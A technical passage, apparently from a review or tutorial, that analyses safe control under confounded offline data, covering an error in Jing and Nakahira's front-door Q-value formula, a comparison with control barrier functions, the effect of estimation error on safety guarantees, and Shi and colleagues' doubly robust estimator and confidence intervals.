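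The problem arises because $Q_M$ stands for two different quantities. Under the online definition, the controller sets the action, so the action contains no information about the confounder. With one step left in the example, the online $Q_M$ is 0.55 for manoeuvre 1 and 0.95 for manoeuvre 0, whichever order the controller gave. Averaging these values over the mediator gives 0.59, the correct safety of order 1.

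But the regression in equation 44 estimates the offline $Q_M$, which depends on the recorded order. When that order is 1, $Q_M$ is 1 for manoeuvre 1 and 0.9 for manoeuvre 0. Equation 54 fixes the action at order 1 and takes a weighted average of these two values, which is again the confounded 0.99.

Equation 43 mixes up the two definitions. Jing and Nakahira justify it by noting that the online distribution can be consistently estimated from offline data. The front-door formula does provide such an estimate, but this does not make the online and offline distributions equal. For order 1 and manoeuvre 1, the probability of a safe next state is 0.55 online and 1 offline.

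The mistake does not build up over the episode, because the fitting procedure uses equation 52, which averages over recorded actions correctly. The control algorithm uses equation 54 only afterwards, to convert the finished $Q_M$ into a Q-value for each available action. But these Q-values determine which actions the controller may take.

Jing and Nakahira permit an action if its safety value is at least the reference policy's average:

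$$Q^\pi(x,k,u) - \sum_{\tilde u} \pi(\tilde u \mid x,k)\,Q^\pi(x,k,\tilde u) \ge 0$$

In the example, with one step left and a reference policy that picks both actions equally often, the two calculations give opposite answers.

| | Safety from equation 54 | Margin | Correct safety | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.99 | +0.04 (allowed) | 0.59 | −0.16 (forbidden) |
| Action 0 | 0.91 | −0.04 (forbidden) | 0.91 | +0.16 (allowed) |

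Equation 54 rules out the safer action and allows only the more dangerous one. With more steps left, the margins become smaller but keep their signs. A controller that obeyed this condition would take action 1 every time and complete five steps safely in 7 percent of episodes. The reference policy does so in 24 percent, and always taking action 0 would do so in 62 percent. Using equation 52 for the reference policy's average would not solve the problem, because that average would then be 0.75 and the condition would allow both actions.

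The error does not affect the theorems about the safety condition, which assume a correct Q-function. Jing and Nakahira present the mediator method as one example of how to obtain that function. Their driving simulation does not test equation 54, because the simulation has no mediator and they gave the controller an unbiased Q-function from the start. The controller's success there is therefore not evidence that the mediator calculation works.

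Jing and Nakahira revised the abstract for the version published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They now describe the shift between offline and online data as "spurious", because it can occur even when the underlying dynamics stay the same. The revised abstract does not cover the mediator calculation, so it does not resolve the inconsistency.

The correction is simple. Shi and colleagues define $Q_M$ from the recorded data throughout and average over the recorded action whenever they use it. Equations 53 and 54 should do the same:

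$$Q^\pi(x,k,u) = \sum_m P_{\text{offline}}(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P_{\text{offline}}(u' \mid x)\, Q_M^\pi(x,k,u',m)$$

A programmer can also detect the error without knowing anything about the confounder. The average of the Q-values over the reference policy should equal the $V$ from equation 52. In the example, equation 54 gives an average of 0.95, while equation 52 gives 0.75.

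## From the safety value to a limit on actions

Jing and Nakahira use the corrected Q-values, which are probabilities of finishing the episode safely, to rule out the riskier actions at each step. The controller chooses freely among the rest, so it can still pursue another goal, such as a short journey time.

### The safety condition

At time $t$, with $H-t$ steps left, the condition permits action $u$ in state $x$ if

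$$S(x,u,t) = Q^\pi(x,H-t,u) - \sum_{\tilde u} \pi(\tilde u \mid x,H-t)\,Q^\pi(x,H-t,\tilde u) \;\ge\; 0$$

An action must be at least as safe as the reference policy's average, and $S$ is the margin by which it passes or fails.

Take a car in Jing and Nakahira's driving simulation at position 7, with speed 4 and one step left. The car will end at position 11, where the speed limit is 3. The slipperiness of the road is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the reference policy picks each of the five inputs equally often. The published transition probabilities give these values:

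| Input | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within the limit | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Margin over the average, 0.46 | +0.16 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Permitted | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A controller that maximizes speed will choose −2, which breaks the limit about half the time, although −3 is clearly safer. The condition compares actions with the reference policy rather than with a fixed standard of safety.

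The reference policy itself can fail the condition. In this state, it picks a forbidden input 60 percent of the time. It serves only as a basis for comparison and does not need to control the car.

Jing and Nakahira's Lemma 3.3 connects the margin to the safety value. While at least one step remains, the Bellman equation makes the first term of $S$ equal to the expected safety value of the next state. The second term is the safety value of the current state, by definition. Therefore

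$$S(x,u,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(\hat X_{t+1},H-t-1) \mid \hat X_t=x,\,U_t=u\big] - V^\pi(x,H-t)$$

where $\hat X_t$ is the modified process, in which unsafe states are absorbing. The condition permits exactly those actions that do not lower the expected safety value. To check this second form directly, the controller would need the online transition probabilities. With the first form it needs only the Q-values, five per step in the driving example.

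### Why expected safety cannot fall

Jing and Nakahira set the following objective for every time $t$ from 0 to $H$:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi,\pi}(X_t \in \mathcal{C},\dots,X_H \in \mathcal{C} \mid X_0=x_0) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The online policy $\hat\pi$ chooses the actions before time $t$, and the reference policy $\pi$ chooses them from $t$ onwards. By Theorem 3.2, the objective holds if the reference policy's long-term safe probability from $x_0$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ and every online action satisfies the safety condition.

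1. At time 0 the safety value is $V^\pi(x_0,H)$, which equals the reference policy's long-term safe probability. By assumption, it is above $1-\varepsilon$.
2. Suppose the modified process is in a safe state at time $t$. By Lemma 3.3, a permitted action leaves the expected safety value at the next step at least as high as it is now. In an unsafe state the value is 0 and stays 0.
3. Averaging over all the states that the process might occupy at time $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(\hat X_{t+1},H-t-1)] \ge \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(\hat X_t,H-t)]$.
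4. Applying this inequality from time 0 onwards shows that the expected safety value stays above $1-\varepsilon$ at every later time.
5. In the real process, the probability in the objective is the average of $\Psi^\pi(X_t,t)$. This is at least as large as the average in the modified process. The two agree on every path that has been safe so far, and on the other paths the modified process scores 0 while the real one may have recovered. The objective therefore holds. ∎

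The last step of the printed proof uses the real and modified averages interchangeably. They can differ, but only in a direction that keeps the theorem true.

### From the remaining steps to the whole episode

The objective is weaker than it looks because none of its conditions covers a whole episode under the online policy. At $t=0$, the condition concerns only the reference policy, because the online policy has not yet acted. At $t=H$, it requires only the final state to be safe.

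Suppose a controller causes a brief violation with probability 0.1 at each of five steps, independently, and the reference policy would never cause one. At any time $t \ge 1$, the probability that the system is safe and would stay safe under the reference policy is 0.9. The objective therefore holds at every time with $\varepsilon=0.1$, but only 59 percent of episodes ($0.9^5$) have no violation.

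The safety condition would rule this controller out, because its action has a safety of 0.9 and the reference policy's average is 1. The condition guarantees more than the objective asks for, and the same proof establishes the stronger result. Because unsafe states are absorbing, the expected safety value at time $H$ is the probability that the online policy completes the whole episode safely, and step 4 of the proof gives

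$$\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(X_0 \in \mathcal{C},\dots,X_H \in \mathcal{C} \mid X_0=x_0) \;\ge\; \Psi^\pi(x_0,0)$$

The controller is at least as likely as the reference policy to complete the episode safely. This is the whole-episode criterion, and the guarantee is not weakened by adding up the risks of separate steps.

Keeping track of the margins turns the inequality into an equation. By Lemma 3.3, each step changes the expected safety value by the expected margin of the action taken, so

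$$\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(X_0 \in \mathcal{C},\dots,X_H \in \mathcal{C} \mid X_0=x_0) = \Psi^\pi(x_0,0) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi}\big[S(\hat X_t,U_t,t)\big]$$

The two-state example with orders and manoeuvres illustrates this. The reference policy gives each order half the time, and the condition permits only order 0. Over five steps, a controller that obeys the condition has these probabilities:

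| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being safe so far | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Reference policy's safety over the remaining steps | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Expected safety value (product of the two) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The expected safety value starts at 24 percent, the value for the reference policy. It rises at every step, as one of the controller's orders replaces one that the reference policy would have chosen at random. It ends at 62 percent, the value for the controller.

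### A permitted action always exists

A limit on actions is of little use if the controller can reach a state where it forbids everything. Theorem 3.4 excludes this. Let $u^*$ be the action with the highest Q-value in the current state. The reference policy's average cannot exceed the largest value it averages over, so

$$Q^\pi(x,k,u^*) \ge \sum_{\tilde u} \pi(\tilde u \mid x,k)\,Q^\pi(x,k,\tilde u)$$

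and $u^*$ satisfies the condition. ∎

With infinitely many actions, there may be no highest value, but the result still holds. If every action's value were below the average, the average would be below itself, which is impossible.

Jing and Nakahira contrast this with a 2020 method by Srinivasan and colleagues, which also expresses safety as a Q-function but assumes that some action can bring the system back to safety. Theorem 3.4 doesn't need this assumption because its standard is relative. Even on ice where every input leads to a crash 99 times in 100, the condition permits at least one input.

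To choose among the permitted actions, the controller starts from the action $u^{n}$ that it would prefer if safety were no concern. It then solves

$$U_t = \arg\min_{u}\; d(u^{n},u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(X_t,u,t) \ge 0$$

where $d$ measures how far an action departs from the preferred one. If the preferred action passes, the controller takes it. Otherwise it takes the nearest action that does. Jing and Nakahira note that a designer can also add a reward to this objective.

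The rule does not restrict actions in an unsafe state, where every Q-value is 0, so every action has a margin of 0 and passes. A car that has just broken the speed limit may accelerate freely. This hardly matters after a collision, but a speeding car can still slow down. A designer would need a separate rule for unsafe states, such as braking as hard as possible. Theorem 3.2 would still hold, because actions taken after a violation do not affect the modified process.

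### Choosing the reference policy

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the safety condition. It enters only through the requirement that the reference policy already be safe enough at the start. The choice of reference policy therefore determines both how strong the guarantee is and how much freedom the controller has. In the two-state example with five steps:

| Reference policy | Guaranteed safety | Permitted orders |
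|---|---|---|
| Always order 1 | 0.07 | both |
| Each order half the time | 0.24 | order 0 only |
| Always order 0 | 0.62 | order 0 only |

The second row is a poor choice because it restricts the controller as much as the third but gives a much lower guarantee. In general, a more cautious reference policy raises the guarantee and removes riskier actions.

To find the most cautious policy, an analyst can replace the average over $\pi$ in the Bellman equation with a maximum:

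$$V^*(x,k) = \max_u \sum_{x'} P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u)\,V^*(x',k-1)$$

for safe $x$, working backwards from the last step as before. The records must then cover every action in every state the calculation uses. The resulting policy gives the highest safety that any controller without access to the confounder can achieve. If even this policy starts below $1-\varepsilon$, the target is out of reach, and the remedy has to be a better sensor, a shorter task or a different starting point.

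If the reference policy is safer than the target requires, the condition leaves the surplus unused. Suppose its safety value starts at 0.95, the target is 0.80 and the episode has ten steps. The equation for the sum of margins shows that the controller could take actions with margins as low as −0.015 and still meet the target, since ten such steps reduce safety by at most 0.15.

The guarantee is also an average over what might happen after the start. Of trips that begin with a safety value of 0.80, half might reach an open road with a value of 0.99 and half a crowded road with a value of 0.61. From the crowded road onwards, the condition preserves only the 0.61. Requiring at least 80 percent safety from every state along the way takes a different rule, and there may be no action that satisfies it.

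The average also covers the confounder. In the driving example, braking at −3 keeps the car within the limit 62 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time when slipperiness is 1 and 47 percent when it is 3, two cases the controller cannot distinguish.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often limit actions with a *control barrier function*. This is a score $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum gap. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the version for systems that move in steps. If there is no randomness, an action passes when

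$$h(x') \ge \alpha\,h(x)$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The score can shrink by at most a factor of $\alpha$ per step, so it never becomes negative and the system stays safe forever. With $\alpha$ near 1 the controller slows down well before the boundary, while with $\alpha=0$ it may go right up to it.

Random disturbances of unlimited size make a permanent guarantee impossible, because a large enough one eventually pushes the system out of any bounded safe set. Cosner and colleagues therefore limit the expected score and bound the risk over a fixed number of steps. Their condition is

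$$\mathbb{E}[h(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t=x,\,U_t=u] \ge \alpha\,h(x) + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that tightens the test if positive and loosens it if negative. If $\eta=0$, the condition holds in every state and $h$ never exceeds $\bar h$, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least

$$\frac{h(x_0)}{\bar h}\,\alpha^H$$

For $\alpha=0.99$ and a start at the maximum score, this is 90 percent for ten steps and 37 percent for a hundred.

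The proof resembles that of Theorem 3.2, because both track an expected value from step to step. The barrier argument needs an extra inequality to convert an expected score into a probability, and the conversion loses precision. Cosner and colleagues simulated 500 trajectories of an object that the controller had to keep inside a square, and found the bound quite conservative compared with observed safety. The safety value is already a probability, so it needs no conversion.

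Barrier functions also require more work in advance, because the engineer must find a score for which every state has an action that passes the test. But the test needs only a one-step forecast, whereas the safety value requires a calculation over the whole episode before the controller starts.

Looking one step ahead is risky when danger takes longer to appear. Jing and Nakahira give the example of a child who steps out from behind a bus. A score based on visible obstacles may be well above zero until the child appears, and by then the car may be unable to stop. Small risks at each step also add up over a long task. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by building the long-term probability into a condition that a controller can check one step at a time.

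Confounding causes a separate error in the one-step forecast. In the two-state example with orders, let the safe state have a score of 1 and the unsafe state a score of −1, and set $\alpha=0.8$ and $\eta=0$. From the safe state, an order passes if the expected next score is at least 0.8.

| | Expected score from the records | Verdict | True expected score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.98 | pass | 0.18 | fail |
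| Order 0 | 0.82 | pass | 0.82 | pass |

A controller that prefers order 1 would give it every time, and the test would never reject it. Jing and Nakahira's condition can fail in the same way with an uncorrected Q-function.

Barrier functions can sometimes rely on recorded data. Cosner and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on a path one metre wide and estimated the random disturbances to its motion from 15 minutes of walking data. The controller used to collect these data chose the robot's speed and turning from its heading alone, so no hidden factor could have influenced both the commands and the robot's next position. In 50 trials per controller, the robot left the path less often, and by smaller distances, with a barrier controller that used these estimates than with a standard one.

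Among more recent barrier methods, *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) guarantees safety over a finite number of steps with a probability chosen in advance, and one of its techniques uses sampled disturbances. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns the barrier function from recorded demonstrations and avoids evaluating actions that the records do not support. It describes its guarantees as empirical, because the learned barrier and dynamics contain errors, and proposes formal verification and statistical calibration as next steps. Neither sampling nor calibration would correct for confounding if the samples came from the same confounded log.

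### The driving simulation

Jing and Nakahira use the slippery road to compare their condition with the barrier test of Cosner and colleagues. The speed limit is 3 on the first four positions of every ten and 5 on the other six. Slipperiness is 1, 2 or 3 on the first three positions of every six, and 0 or 1 on the other three. Random disturbances change the input by up to 1 and the speed by up to 2. Each trip starts at position 0 with speed 0 and lasts ten steps ($H=10$), and the target is 80 percent safety ($\varepsilon=0.2$).

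Both controllers take the highest input that their test permits. The first uses the safety condition, with a reference policy that picks all five inputs equally often. The second uses the barrier test with probabilities from the confounded log. Jing and Nakahira ran 100 simulations of 100 trips for each controller. They plotted the probability of being within the limit at each step and the probability in their objective at each time, both with 95 percent confidence intervals. They report that only the first controller met the objective.

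The first controller started with an unbiased Q-function, so the experiment tests only the limit on actions. Neither plot shows how often a controller completed a trip without a violation.

The reference policy also appears to fall short of what Theorem 3.2 requires. The published transition probabilities imply that a car picking its inputs at random breaks the limit at least once in about 11 percent of trips by step 5 and in about 26 percent by step 10. The reference policy therefore starts with a long-term safe probability of about 0.74, below the required 0.80. The theorem then guarantees the controller only 74 percent, and any higher probability of safety comes from the margins of the actions it happened to take. The objective at $t=0$, which depends only on the reference policy, would also not be met. This conflicts with the reported result, unless the simulation used settings that differ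 from the printed ones.

The barrier controller's failure is hard to attribute to confounding. Jing and Nakahira set $\alpha=0.01$ and $\eta=-0.5$ and state that Cosner and colleagues' bound then guarantees the 80 percent target. For negative $\eta$, that bound limits the probability of leaving the safe set to at most

$$\frac{\bar h-h(x_0)}{\bar h}\,\alpha^H + \frac{\bar h(1-\alpha)-\eta}{\bar h}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\alpha^{i-1}$$

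The score in the simulation never exceeds 1, so $\bar h=1$. The first term is negligible and the second is about $1.49 \times 1.01$, or 1.5. A probability never exceeds 1, so these settings guarantee nothing, even with correct transition probabilities.

They also make the test very lenient. In the earlier example, the car is at position 7 with speed 4, about to enter the zone where the limit is 3. If it accelerates, its expected score at the next step is about −0.23, which is on the unsafe side of the boundary. The test requires only about −0.49, so the controller accelerates and has a 38 percent chance of being within the limit. Confounding does not affect this decision, because the simulated driver accelerates 1 percent of the time in this state at every level of slipperiness, so the recorded and true probabilities of accelerating are the same.

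In other states, confounding makes the test stricter about acceleration. The driver accelerates more often where the road has more grip, which also lets the car gain more speed, so acceleration appears to raise the speed more in the log than it does on an average stretch. Any acceleration that passes the test with the recorded probabilities would therefore also pass with the true ones. Confounding can mislead the controller only when it chooses a lower input, such as gentle braking.

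Running the barrier test twice with the same settings, once with recorded probabilities and once with online ones, would isolate the effect of confounding. It would also show how much of the first controller's advantage comes from looking beyond the next step. The barrier test cannot use a Q-function, as Jing and Nakahira point out, but it could use one-step probabilities corrected with the front-door formula.

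## What estimation error does to the guarantee

Jing and Nakahira prove their guarantee for a controller that has the exact Q-values of the reference policy. In practice, an analyst estimates these values from a limited number of records, and some estimates will be too high. Neither their theorems nor their driving simulation, which used an unbiased Q-function, shows how much such errors weaken the guarantee, but a bound on this effect follows from their proof.

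### How the loss adds up

Let $\hat Q$ be the estimated Q-function, and suppose it is never off by more than $\eta$:

$$|\hat Q(x,k,u) - Q^\pi(x,k,u)| \le \eta \quad \text{for every safe state } x,\ \text{every } k \ge 1 \text{ and every action } u$$

(This $\eta$ is unrelated to the constant in the barrier test.) The controller can check only the estimated margin:

$$\hat S(x,u,t) = \hat Q(x,H-t,u) - \sum_{\tilde u} \pi(\tilde u \mid x,H-t)\,\hat Q(x,H-t,\tilde u)$$

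1. The first term may be too high by $\eta$ and the average too low by $\eta$. An action with $\hat S \ge 0$ can therefore have a true margin as low as $-2\eta$.
2. The true margin is the change in expected safety value, so each permitted action lowers that value by at most $2\eta$. In an unsafe state the value is already 0.
3. If the safety value starts above $1-\varepsilon$, the expected safety value after $t$ steps is at least $1-\varepsilon-2\eta t$.

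At $t=H$, the expected safety value is the probability that the controller completes the whole episode safely. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $H=10$ and $\eta=0.005$, the guarantee falls from 0.8 to 0.7, even though each estimate is off by at most half a percentage point.

The bound is slightly too pessimistic when the reference policy often picks the action in question, because the error in that action's value appears in both terms and partly cancels. The exact worst case is $2\eta\,(1-\pi(u \mid x,H-t))$. In the driving simulation, where the reference policy picks each of five inputs equally often, the worst case is $1.6\eta$, and the guarantee after ten steps is 0.72.

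The loss can occur even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose an action has a true margin of −0.01 and its estimated margin has a standard error of 0.01. The action then passes the test in about 16 percent of possible logs. A controller that ranks this action highest will take it in all of those cases, at every step where the same error occurs.

Longer episodes need much more accurate estimates. To keep the total loss to at most 0.05, $\eta$ can be no larger than 0.0025 for a ten-step episode and 0.00025 for a hundred-step episode. If the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of records, the hundred-step episode needs a hundred times as many records as the ten-step one.

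The Q-values are also harder to estimate in a longer episode. Suppose the estimated probability of any set of next states is within $\nu$ of the true one. With $k$ steps left, the error in the safety value is then at most $k\nu$, because each step adds at most $\nu$ to the error carried back from later steps. Adding up the possible losses gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} 2k\nu = \nu H(H+1)$$

For ten steps and $\nu=0.001$, this is 0.11.

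### Adding a margin

The controller can avoid this loss by taking only actions with $\hat S \ge 2\eta$, since their true margin cannot be negative. But Theorem 3.4 then no longer guarantees that some action always passes, because it only ensures an action with an estimated margin of at least zero, not $2\eta$.

The stricter test can rule out every action in a state where the choice of action hardly matters. In the driving simulation, a stationary car at position 0 with one step left will stay within the limit whichever of the five inputs is chosen. All five have a margin of exactly zero, so none of them passes.

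In such states the controller can draw its action from the reference policy. The expected margin is then

$$\sum_u \pi(u \mid x,k)\,S(x,u,t) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x,k)\,Q^\pi(x,k,u) - \sum_{\tilde u} \pi(\tilde u \mid x,k)\,Q^\pi(x,k,\tilde u) = 0$$

with $k=H-t$. The expected safety value stays the same, regardless of how poor the estimates are. The controller must draw at random with the reference policy's own probabilities. If it instead takes the action with the highest estimated value, the expected safety value can still fall by up to $2\eta$.

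This means that the reference policy, until now only a basis for comparison, may have to drive the car, and a policy that picks inputs at random is a poor choice for that. At position 7 with speed 4, braking at −3 keeps the car within the limit 62 percent of the time, while a random input does so 46 percent of the time. If $\eta$ were 0.12, even an estimated margin of 0.16 would be too small, and the controller would pick at random. The guarantee would hold, but the car would miss the safer option. A cautious reference policy with one fixed action per state works better, because that action has a margin of exactly zero and is always available as a default.

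The starting value needs a separate margin because Theorem 3.2 requires the reference policy's true safety to exceed $1-\varepsilon$ at the start, and the analyst has only an estimate that may be $\eta$ too high. The estimate must therefore exceed $1-\varepsilon+\eta$. The comparison of options below uses the same numbers as before.

| Rule | Estimated safety needed at the start | Guaranteed safety over ten steps |
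|---|---|---|
| No margins | 0.80 | 0.695 |
| Margin at the start only | 0.805 | 0.70 |
| Margins at the start and for every action, with the fallback | 0.805 | 0.80 |
| Larger margin at the start, none for actions | 0.905 | 0.80 |

The last row may suit a short task with a very safe reference policy, because the controller keeps its full choice of actions.

A single $\eta$ for all actions is needlessly conservative when some actions appear often in the log and others rarely. With separate lower and upper limits for each Q-value, an analyst can permit an action if its lower limit is at least the average upper limit under the reference policy. Rare actions then need a wider margin than common ones.

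Whichever version the analyst uses, the error limits hold only with some probability, say 95 percent, because any method can fail on an unrepresentative log. The guarantee is then that, for at least 95 percent of possible logs, the resulting controller completes at least 80 percent of episodes safely. Averaged over both logs and episodes, the probability of a safe episode is at least $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$.

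### An estimator that corrects its own mistakes

Shi and colleagues estimate a policy's value from confounded records that include a mediator, and attach a confidence interval. The value, $J(\pi)$, is the expected discounted total of rewards or costs over episodes with no fixed end. Their estimator combines two simpler ones.

The *direct estimator* fits $Q_M$, then averages it over the starting states, the recorded actions and the mediator values that the new policy would produce, as in the front-door recursion. The estimate is biased if the fitted $Q_M$ is wrong.

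The *importance-sampling estimator* needs no Q-function. It multiplies each recorded reward by two weights:

$$\omega^\pi(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \frac{P^\pi(X_t=x)}{P_\infty(x)}, \qquad \rho(x,u',m) = \frac{P^\pi(m \mid x)}{P(m \mid x,u')}$$

Here $P^\pi(m \mid x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)P(m \mid x,u)$ is the probability of the mediator value under the new policy, and $P_\infty$ is the long-run distribution of states in the records. The first weight corrects for how often the new policy would visit the state, and the second is the mediator ratio from the front-door calculation. The average weighted reward, divided by $1-\gamma$, estimates $J(\pi)$.

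An older approach multiplies together the weights of all the steps in an episode. In the example with orders and manoeuvres, the largest single-step weight was 9, so five such steps would have a combined weight of $9^5$, or 59,049. Using $\omega^\pi$ avoids this product, but the estimate still has a larger variance than the direct one.

Shi and colleagues start from the direct estimate and add the average of three correction terms over all recorded steps. Write $\bar Q(x,m) = \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid x)\,Q_M(x,u',m)$ for the value of setting the mediator to $m$. The terms are

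$$\psi_1 = \frac{\omega^\pi(X)\,\rho(X,U,M)}{1-\gamma}\Big[R + \gamma V^\pi(X') - Q_M(X,U,M)\Big]$$

$$\psi_2 = \frac{\omega^\pi(X)}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{\pi(U \mid X)}{P(U \mid X)}\Big[\bar Q(X,M) - \sum_m P(m \mid X,U)\,\bar Q(X,m)\Big]$$

$$\psi_3 = \frac{\omega^\pi(X)}{1-\gamma}\sum_m P^\pi(m \mid X)\Big[Q_M(X,U,m) - \bar Q(X,m)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the recorded reward and $X'$ the recorded next state. Each bracket compares something in the records with what a fitted model predicts for it. The first tests the Q-function, the second the mediator model and the third the model of recorded actions. If all the models are right, the brackets average zero and the corrections vanish.

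The 10,000 records of orders and manoeuvres show what each term does. There is only one step and one safe state, so $\gamma=0$ and $\omega^\pi=1$. The true safety of order 1 is 0.59. Suppose the analyst makes one of three mistakes.

| Mistake | Direct estimate | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_M$ ignores the recorded order and uses 0.85 for manoeuvre 1 and 0.964 for manoeuvre 0 | 0.861 | $\psi_1$: −0.271 | 0.59 |
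| The mediator model has the machine obeying order 1 in 95 percent of cases instead of 90 | 0.57 | $\psi_2$: +0.02 | 0.59 |
| The action model puts order 1 at 40 percent of the records instead of 25 | 0.67 | $\psi_3$: −0.08 | 0.59 |

The corrections leave some error when two models are wrong at once. With the first two mistakes together, the final estimate is 0.573. Its error of 0.017 is far smaller than the 0.27 that the faulty $Q_M$ causes by itself.

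For decisions over many steps, Shi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the mediator model is correct and either $\omega^\pi$ is correct or both $Q_M$ and the model of recorded actions are. Both cases require a correct mediator model because the analyst uses it to fit both $Q_M$ and $\omega^\pi$.

### The confidence interval

The confidence interval needs stronger conditions than the point estimate. The errors in all four fitted functions ($Q_M$, $\omega^\pi$ and the models for the mediator and the recorded action) must shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded episodes. This rate is enough because the remaining bias behaves like a product of two errors, as in the example with two mistakes. With 10,000 episodes, $N^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, and two errors below 0.1 multiply to less than 0.01. This is $N^{-1/2}$, the scale of the random variation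 in the estimate. Flexible methods such as neural networks can reach this rate under suitable conditions.

The interval is

$$\hat J(\pi) \pm z_{\alpha/2}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates from single episodes and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Shi and colleagues prove that its coverage, the share of logs for which the interval contains the true value, approaches 95 percent as $N$ grows. They give no bound on the shortfall for a particular $N$. Recording longer episodes helps only up to a point, because part of the variance comes from differences between starting states.

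In their first simulation, they deliberately corrupted the models by adding random noise to the Q-function, multiplying the action probabilities by random factors between 0.75 and 1, or shifting $\omega^\pi$ by 0.5 in each of the two states. The estimates still converged when the mediator model was intact and one of the two sets of models was correct.

Their second simulation compared the estimator with methods that assume no confounding, and it also tested the intervals. The new interval contained the true value in close to 95 percent of the 400 repetitions.

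Coverage was also close to 95 percent in 500 repetitions on the simulator that Shi and colleagues built from ride-hailing records. The standard intervals missed the true value too often there when the log was large. More records make an interval narrower, and a narrower interval around the wrong centre is more likely to exclude the true value.

The interval for the real ride-hailing records, from 0.03 to 1.23, only just excludes zero. A safety margin of half a percentage point would need far greater precision.

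### Certifying one policy and limiting every action

An interval like this can decide whether one fixed policy meets a cost budget. The analyst needs only the upper end, so a one-sided limit is enough:

$$\hat J_c(\pi) + z_{\alpha}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N} \le \kappa$$

with $z_\alpha=1.645$ for 95 percent confidence. Suppose the delivery company with a budget of 0.4 unsafe steps per trip estimates 0.30 for a new policy, and the single-trip estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 400 recorded trips the upper limit is 0.42, so the policy fails the test. With 1,600 trips the limit is 0.36 and it passes.

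The company must choose the policy before looking at the test data. If it tries fifty policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate is probably too low. The usual remedy is to choose the policy using one part of the records and test it on the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this for decisions between two options. The method learns a policy that may abstain, uses the existing policy's choice wherever the learned policy abstains, and adopts the combination only if a test on held-out data certifies an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the rate of false certifications was at most 5 percent.

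Limiting every action with the condition $\hat S \ge 2\eta$ requires error bounds that hold for all states, actions and times together, since the controller may reach any of them and tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. With 50 states, 10 time steps and 5 actions, there are 2,500 Q-values. If each had its own 95 percent interval, about 125 intervals would miss the true value. For all 2,500 to hold together with 95 percent confidence, a simple correction widens each interval from 1.96 to about 4.26 standard errors. Offsetting this takes nearly five times as many records. The correction can't be used with continuous states, because there are infinitely many Q-values. Shi and colleagues extend their theory to several policies at once, but only to a fixed number.

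An analyst can avoid some of this difficulty by certifying the finished controller. Once the Q-function, the margin and the preferred actions are fixed, the controller is a policy whose action depends only on the state and the number of steps left. The analyst can build it from half of the records and estimate its safety from the other half, which requires one lower limit instead of thousands. With a one-step error of $\nu=0.001$, the estimated safety of a fixed policy over ten steps is off by at most $H\nu=0.01$, compared with a possible loss of 0.11 from limiting actions step by step.

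Such a certificate covers the average starting state and gives no assurance about any particular one. If the controller rarely departs from the reference policy, comparing the two becomes unreliable because the variance of the estimated difference approaches zero. Shi and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance in this case.

Their theorems also do not cover the safety value directly, because they assume that the distribution of recorded states stays the same over time. The relabelled records violate this, since the countdown falls at every step and unsafe states are absorbing. Estimating whole-episode safety would need a version of the estimator with separate weights for each time step.

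### Actions that the records seldom contain

Estimates are least reliable for rare actions, so a program that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick rare actions that happened to do well in a few cases. The standard remedy is *pessimism*, ranking actions by a lower bound on their value instead of the best estimate. In a model without a mediator, this usually requires a lower bound on the Q-function in each round of fitting that holds in all states at once. Each round's target depends on the bound from the previous round.

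Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Causal Reinforcement Learning with Mediators for Confounded Offline Data*, found a simpler way to handle estimation error when there is a mediator. Their method, PESCAL, lowers the estimated mediator probabilities without adjusting the Q-function. This is enough because the controller's action enters the front-door formula only through these probabilities. The rest of the formula weights recorded actions by their frequency, so errors for rare actions have little effect.

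1. Estimate the mediator probabilities, the frequencies of recorded actions and the best achievable $Q_M$. The last step uses fitted Q-iteration with front-door averaging, a method that Wang, Shi and colleagues call CAL.
2. Subtract the lowest possible value from $Q_M$ so that it is never negative. The safety value is a probability and would not need this step.
3. Calculate an uncertainty $\Delta(x,u,m)$ for each mediator probability, set to 1.96 standard errors.
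4. In each state, take the action that maximises

$$\sum_m \big[\hat P(m \mid x,u) - \Delta(x,u,m)\big] \sum_{u'} \hat P(u' \mid x)\, \hat Q_M(x,u',m)$$

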